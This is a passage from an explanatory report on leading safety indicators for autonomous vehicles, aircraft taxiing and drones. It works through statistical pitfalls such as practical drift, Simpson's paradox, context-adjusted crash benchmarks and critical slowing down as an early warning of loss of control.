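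The estimate applies only while conditions stay much the same, so the company should restart it when it enters a new city or changes the software. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the causes, and it does not measure severity, so a rare new cause counts the same whether it is a plastic bag or a pedestrian under the car. It omits surprises that leave no trace in the data, and staff can lower it by filing new events under old headings.

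Surprise counts are most useful when they lead to new entries in the hazard analysis. A Delft University of Technology thesis by Selva Kumar (2024) combines safety performance indicators based on UL 4600 with a search for unknown hazardous scenarios, because such scenarios keep emerging as developers extend the operational design domain.

### Evidence that leading indicators predict harm

There is some evidence that a structured search finds useful warning signs. Ioannis Dokas and colleagues extended STPA with steps for choosing the data and sensors that would reveal a failed assumption, and tried the extended method at a drinking water treatment plant. According to Leveson, they identified 43 warning signs, of which the plant already used only six. Its managers and staff considered 14 important enough to include in their safety management system. Their judgment drew on experience, but it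 does not show that the signs preceded contaminated water more often than chance would explain.

Methods other than STPA can also produce leading indicators. *Developing Leading Safety Indicators using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Finkelstein, Costantino and colleagues, 2021) derives them from a model of how the tasks in everyday work affect each other, using the transfer of hazardous materials between road tankers and storage tanks as an example. A fair comparison of the two methods would test which one's indicators better predict later incidents at similar sites.

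*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance in the* (2023) compares 33 safety metrics for driverless cars, including the time left before a collision if nobody brakes, and finds no consensus on an acceptable set after more than half a century of research. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, a study for a proposed regulator of automated vehicles, recommends combining leading and lagging indicators. Leading indicators produce much more data than lagging ones, but TRL says their correlation with risk has yet to be established.

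The Waymo cases of 2025 and 2026 are individual warnings, and they do not test how well such warnings predict later problems. In hindsight, the dispatchers' trouble with the company's hotline in June 2025 looks like a good leading indicator of the backlog during the power cut, but the public record does not show how many similar complaints were followed by no problem. The illegal school bus passes revealed a dangerous fault, but because none caused a collision, they cannot be used to estimate how often such a pass leads to an injury.

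Measuring that link takes a lot of data. In the pedestrian example, if one in 1,000 late detections ended in a collision, 10,000 of them would lead to about 10 collisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still run from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. No responsible company would let 10,000 late detections accumulate without changing the software, and each change could alter the link the company was trying to measure. Companies could collect enough data sooner by pooling it, but only if they all defined a late detection in the same way.

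## How operating context changes a leading indicator: aircraft taxiing and road fleets

Even if every company defined a late detection the same way, pooled figures could still mislead, because vehicles work in different conditions. Ten late detections a month might be normal for a fleet that drives in fog but alarming for one that drives in sunshine. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) therefore shows how to set safety performance indicators for a particular operating context. Its example is an aircraft that, like the one with TaxiNet, uses a neural network to follow the centreline. The paper's numbers are all illustrative.

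### A safeguard on a wet runway

The aircraft taxis at 25 knots at dusk, in poor visibility, on a wet runway without crosswind. It could run off the side if the controller develops a fault or the camera cannot see the markings. In the second case, a safeguard has to cut off the neural network before its wrong estimates steer the aircraft away from the line. If the aircraft still drifts too far, emergency braking is the last protection.

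In 32 tests before deployment, the cut-off worked 24 times and failed 8 times. Denney and Pai describe its true success rate with a beta distribution, Beta(24, 8), which shows how plausible each possible rate is. The mean is 24/32, or 0.75, and the standard deviation is about 0.075. Their threshold requires a rate at least one standard deviation above the mean, or about 0.825, which they convert to 8 successes in 10. The indicator therefore allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations in these conditions.

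Now suppose the operators want to clear the runway faster, so they let the network steer for longer before the cut-off. In the next 10 operations, the cut-off fails 4 times. Updating the estimate only requires adding the new counts to the old ones:

Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 30/42 = 0.714

Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the markings are hidden, from 5% to 6.7% of operations, because the cut-off can fail only when the aircraft needs it. They then recalculate the chance of leaving the runway and divide it by the approved value to get the risk ratio:

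| Settings | Chance of leaving the runway, per operation | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As approved | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Later cut-off | 2.4 in 100,000 | 1.49 |
| Later cut-off and later emergency braking | 24 in 100,000 | 15 |

Most of the first rise comes from multiplying two increases. The markings are hidden 1.33 times as often and the cut-off fails 1.14 times as often, which gives a factor of 1.52. The actual ratio is slightly lower, presumably because the risk from controller faults stays the same.

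The second rise is much larger, although emergency braking still works 96% of the time. If nothing else changed between the two calculations, braking must have worked about 99.6% of the time before, so the drop to 96% means ten times as many failures.

### Practical drift

Denney and Pai use this example to explain practical drift, in which a system gradually moves away from its approved level of risk as people relax safeguards to improve performance and see no bad results. They compare it to driving above the speed limit because everyone else does. Even if an aircraft leaves the runway in 24 of every 100,000 operations, there is a 79% chance that none will in 1,000 operations, so the operators may well conclude that the new settings are safe.

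The method has two defences against this drift. First, the definition of a failure stays the same when the operators change a safeguard, so a cut-off later than the original requirement allows still counts as a failure. Second, engineers track the risk ratio over time. After the first change, the risk was still in the "low" category, which covers a wide range of probabilities, but an upward trend in the ratio would reveal the drift.

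The surroundings can change too, for example if the runway markings wear away. Denney and Pai treat this separately from practical drift, because drift comes from changes within the system. Either kind of change could cause four failures in ten operations, so engineers need to record the state of the markings and the cut-off settings as well as the number of failures.

### How well the taxiing indicator would work

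The threshold of 2 failures in 10 often triggers an alarm when nothing has changed. If the true success rate is still 0.75, three or more failures occur in about 47% of all sets of ten operations, and four or more in about 22%. The four failures in the example are therefore weak evidence that the cut-off has become worse. Counting over 100 operations would help a great deal:

| Rule for an alarm | Alarm if the success rate is still 75% | Alarm if it has dropped to 60% |
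|---|---|---|
| 3 or more failures in 10 operations | 47% | 83% |
| 33 or more failures in 100 operations | 4% | 94% |

But if only one operation in ten takes place on a wet runway at dusk, it takes about 1,000 operations to collect these 100.

The updated mean has the opposite problem. The cut-off worked in just 60% of the recent operations, but the mean drops only to 0.714 because the 32 old tests outweigh the 10 new results. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, notes that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. The old tests used the original settings, so they describe a different system once the operators have delayed the cut-off. Engineers should then give those tests less weight or leave them out.

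The example also counts the six operations without a failure in two incompatible ways. It treats them as successes for the cut-off, which means that the markings were hidden and the cut-off worked, but also as operations in which the markings were visible. If the markings were visible, the cut-off had nothing to do, and its estimated success rate should drop to 24/36, or 0.667. If they were hidden all ten times, the estimate for hidden markings should rise to 9.5%. By the same multiplication as before, the risk would increase by a factor of about 1.8 or 2.2 instead of 1.5. An indicator for a safeguard should therefore count only the occasions when the system needed the safeguard.

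### Dividing a risk target among contexts

Denney and Pai start from an overall target of at most one aircraft leaving the runway in a million taxi operations. If 10% of operations take place in the wet conditions at dusk, they set the limit for this context at one in 100,000. But this uses up the whole target:

0.1 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000,000

The other 90% of operations would have to be free of risk. If an airport had ten equally common contexts and gave each of them this limit, every indicator could stay within its threshold while the overall rate was ten times the target. The limits instead have to satisfy

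w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … ≤ overall target

where w is the share of operations in each context and r is the highest rate allowed there. For example, the airport could allocate 40% of the permitted risk to wet operations at dusk. The limit would then be one in 250,000 in that context and one in 1.5 million elsewhere.

These limits depend on the weather staying much the same. If the share of wet operations at dusk doubled to 20%, the overall rate could exceed the target by a third while both indicators stayed within their limits.

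Denney and Pai say that engineers must first divide the target among the contexts, and they leave the combined risk to future work. Their approved risk of 1.6 in 100,000 exceeds the limit of one in 100,000, so the example is useful for its method, but its figures do not form a consistent safety case.

### A falling average that hides a rising risk

A change in the mix of contexts can also hide a deterioration. Suppose a road fleet's monitors raise 1 alarm per 1,000 km in clear weather and 10 in fog. Both rates then rise by 20%, but the fleet drives much less in fog:

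| | Clear weather | Fog | Share of distance in fog | All driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 10 | 50% | 5.5 |
| After | 1.2 | 12 | 10% | 2.28 |

The pooled rate drops by almost 60%, although the fleet has become worse in both clear weather and fog. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The simplest remedy is to stratify the data, which means comparing rates only within each kind of weather.

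A company that wants a single figure can reweight the rates, so that both periods have the same mix of weather. With half the distance in fog, the new rate is

0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 12 = 6.6

which is 20% above 5.5. With a tenth of the distance in fog, the old rate would have been 1.9, and 2.28 is again 20% higher.

The choice of mix matters more when the contexts change by different amounts. Suppose the alarm rate drops from 1 to 0.8 in clear weather and doubles from 10 to 20 in fog. The reweighted rate then rises by 89% if fog makes up half the distance and by 43% if it makes up a tenth, but falls by 9% if it makes up only 1%. A company should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results, and publish the separate rates as well.

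Stratifying the alarm rate by weather also makes it easier to interpret. A rate of 4 alarms per 1,000 km would be a serious deterioration in clear weather but far below normal in fog, where it could mean that the cars have improved or that the monitor no longer recognises fog.

However, rare contexts provide little data. If the fleet drives 10,000 km a month, only 1,000 km are now in fog, where the old rate would produce 10 alarms and the new one 12. Even at the old rate, chance would produce 12 or more alarms in about 30% of months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise, with a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the rate has risen, the company needs enough driving to produce about 165 alarms at the old rate. At 1,000 km of fog driving a month, that takes more than 16 months, compared with just over three when fog made up half the distance.

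Combining the contexts after adjusting for the mix is faster. At the old rates, the current mix should produce 19 alarms a month, so the company would reach 165 alarms in less than nine months. Combining works well if both contexts get worse together, but it can hide a problem that occurs only in fog. Dividing the data further makes the shortage worse, since six yes-or-no conditions, such as rain and darkness, create 64 contexts.

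### How much place and time change crash rates

Researchers at Waymo have used reweighting to compare driverless cars with human drivers. They count crashes, a lagging indicator, but their results show how large the effect of context can be. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided San Francisco, Los Angeles County and the county around Phoenix into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres. They calculated the human crash rate in each cell and weighted it by Waymo's mileage there:

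benchmark = Σ mₛλₛ / Σ mₛ

where λₛ is the human crash rate in cell s and mₛ is the distance Waymo's cars drove in it. The result estimates how often human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places as Waymo.

In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet with 7 crashes per million miles would look 19% worse than human drivers before the adjustment and 13% better after it. The adjustment raised the human rate by 14% around Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles.

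The adjustment also changed as Waymo grew. Its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer crashes than the rest of the city, and the adjusted benchmark was below the city average. The benchmark rose above the average when the service expanded towards the north-east. A rising crash rate during that period could have come from the new streets, even if the software was as safe as before.

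Crash rates also vary with the time of day. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human drivers cover only 1.5% of their mileage between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo's share is about four times as high. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human crash rates in those hours were 2 to 6.2 times the average, depending on the day and crash severity. Adjusting for both place and time raised the human benchmark by 41 to 71%.

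Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than this adjusted benchmark. Without the adjustment, the figure would still have been roughly 69 to 75%. For a fleet with a crash rate closer to the human average, the adjustment could determine whether it looks safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

The researchers all work for the company they are evaluating. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that outsiders can repeat such studies only for operators that publish their fleet's mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by mileage isn't enough, because a fair comparison also depends on the type of road and the operating conditions. For example, Waymo's cars do not operate in very heavy fog, but Chen and colleagues could not adjust for severe weather because nobody has figures for how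 far people drive in it.

### Hard braking and near misses

Crashes are rare on any single road, so safety researchers also count hard braking. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) used data from Google's Android Auto to compare hard braking with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did, and segments with more hard braking generally had more crashes.

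What a given amount of hard braking means depends on the road. The last column follows from the rounded averages for California:

| Type of road | Hard braking per million miles | Crashes per million miles | Hard-braking events per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local roads | 30,000 | 7.5 | About 4,000 |
| Controlled-access highways | 3,000 | 5.1 | About 600 |

A rate of 10,000 hard-braking events per million miles would be a third of the average on a local road and more than three times the average on a controlled-access highway. A fleet that moves from city streets to highways will probably brake hard much less often, but each event may be a more serious warning sign.

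The link between hard braking and crashes also differs between states. If Li and colleagues used natural logarithms, their model implies that a road with twice as much hard braking as an otherwise similar one has about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Their braking data come from recent months and their crash data from the previous ten years. The study therefore shows that hard braking helps identify dangerous places, but not that a rise in hard braking warns of more crashes later.

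Even on one road, how well hard braking indicates danger depends on where it happens. *Framework for Highway Traffic Profiling using Connected Vehicle Data* (2022) describes a data set that counts any braking above 2.638 m/s². A driver at 50 km/h who stops for a traffic light within 35 metres exceeds this threshold without being in danger. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight junctions that found hard braking more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. Drivers who brake hard that far back may have been surprised by a queue.

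Near misses need different thresholds too. A common measure is the time left before a collision if nobody brakes. If the obstacle is stationary and the driver or software takes one second to react, a car can stop only if this time is at least

1 + speed / (2 × braking)

| Speed | Dry road, braking at 5 m/s² | Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2 s | 2.7 s |
| 20 m/s | 3 s | 4.3 s |
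| 30 m/s | 4 s | 6 s |

A 2-second threshold is reasonable on a dry residential street, but on a wet motorway it would miss cases where the car can no longer stop. Using a 6-second threshold everywhere would count many ordinary approaches to parked cars and junctions.

Driverless cars add another difficulty because a software update can change how they brake. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking would have reduced the number of hard-braking events while making the car more dangerous.

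### Slower recovery as a warning

A drone's movements provide hundreds of readings a second, far more than any count of alarms. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses such readings to look for critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches instability. Researchers have used the same effect to study ecosystems and the climate.

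In its simplest form, the recovery follows

xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ + new disturbance

where x is the distance from the intended state and a is the share of it that remains at the next reading. With a = 0.5, the distance halves from one reading to the next. With a = 0.9, halving it takes seven readings, and with a = 1 the system no longer recovers. As a grows, successive readings become more alike. In this model, the correlation between each reading and the next, called lag-1 autocorrelation, is equal to a, so a monitor can estimate it without knowing how the machine works.

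On a real drone, van Beers and colleagues measure rotor speeds because the controller's corrections appear there. They subtract a short moving average to remove the slower movements of normal flight, then calculate the autocorrelation over about a tenth of a second.

#### Simulations of a pendulum

They first simulated a controller that balances a pendulum upright on a moving cart. By multiplying the effect of gravity on the pendulum, they made it harder to balance, and ran 100 simulations at each level:

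| Multiplier | Average error of the angle | Median autocorrelation | Runs in which the pendulum fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0029 rad | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1 (normal) | 0.0024 rad | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.0028 rad | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.0103 rad | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.544 rad | – | 98% |

At a multiplier of 2, the autocorrelation had risen clearly, but the error was no larger than at 0.5. A simple check on the angle would miss this kind of early warning.

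The simulations also show why a fixed threshold would be unreliable. In the first experiment, the pendulum never fell even at a median autocorrelation of 0.83. In a second experiment with lighter carts, it fell in 1% of runs at a median of 0.79, when the cart weighed 0.2 kg. The normal pendulum had a value of 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.71 in the second, apparently because the cart started 10 centimetres off its target in the first. Halving the cart's mass from 2 kg to 1 kg changed the value by a similar amount, from 0.71 to 0.75.

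#### Flights with damaged propellers

In simulated hovering flight, the autocorrelation rose as one rotor lost thrust, even though the drone stayed stable. On a real drone, the researchers cut a propeller to reduce its thrust. With a loss of about 14.5%, the autocorrelation in hover looked no different from a healthy drone's, and it rose only when the drone flew figures of eight. With a loss of 21.5%, the rise was visible in hover. Of five figure-of-eight flights with this damage, three ended in a crash, and in the other two the drone repeatedly climbed out of control.

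A normal reading in hover therefore does not show that a drone can fly a harder manoeuvre safely. Each condition had only five flights, so smaller differences may have gone unnoticed.

*Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger set of 247 flights, some in wind from a large fan, which gives an idea of how well the signal separates damaged drones from undamaged ones. A randomly chosen value from a drone with 10% blade damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, and with 15% damage, 76% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so one reading is weak evidence of slight damage. The researchers included only flights without a crash, which probably leaves out some of the strongest signals.

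They also say that the signal does not reveal the cause of the problem or how close the drone is to losing control. The signal has to be compared with a record of normal flight, and if the drone was already nearly unstable during that flight, the warning may come too late.

In *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of loss of control on data from four drones with 91 real losses of control. Autocorrelation alone caused too many false alarms, so they compared recent values with typical values from normal flight and from loss of control. The warnings came up to 0.9 seconds in advance, which may be enough for an automatic fallback but is hardly enough for a human pilot. The method does not cover collisions or sudden faults, because in those cases the drone does not approach instability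 gradually.

#### What changing wind would do to the signal

The noise in the simulations of the pendulum and the drone had a fixed strength, and each random error was independent of the last. Real wind gets stronger and weaker, and a gust can push in the same direction for several readings. If b is the correlation between one push and the next, the autocorrelation in the simple model becomes

(a + b) / (1 + ab)

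| State of the drone | Disturbances and measurements | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, a = 0.5 | Independent pushes | 0.5 |
| Healthy, a = 0.5 | Independent pushes, twice as strong | 0.5 |
| Healthy, a = 0.5 | Lasting gusts, b = 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Less stable, a = 0.8 | Independent pushes | 0.8 |
| Less stable, a = 0.8 | Independent pushes, with sensor noise as large as the movements | 0.4 |

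A healthy drone in gusty wind can therefore have the same autocorrelation as a less stable drone in calm air, and a noisy sensor can make the less stable drone look healthier than it is. Stronger pushes don't change the autocorrelation if they are independent of one another, but they increase the variance of the drone's movements, which is another common sign of critical slowing down. Doubling the strength of the pushes quadruples the variance.

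Subtracting a moving average removes slow gusts but not rapid turbulence. Operators could compare each flight with earlier ones that had similar wind and the same load and manoeuvre, but they would have little data for rare combinations. The drone could also occasionally give itself a known push and measure how quickly it recovers. Averaging over several pushes would separate its response from the wind, but each push would have to be small enough not to destabilise a drone already close to its limit.
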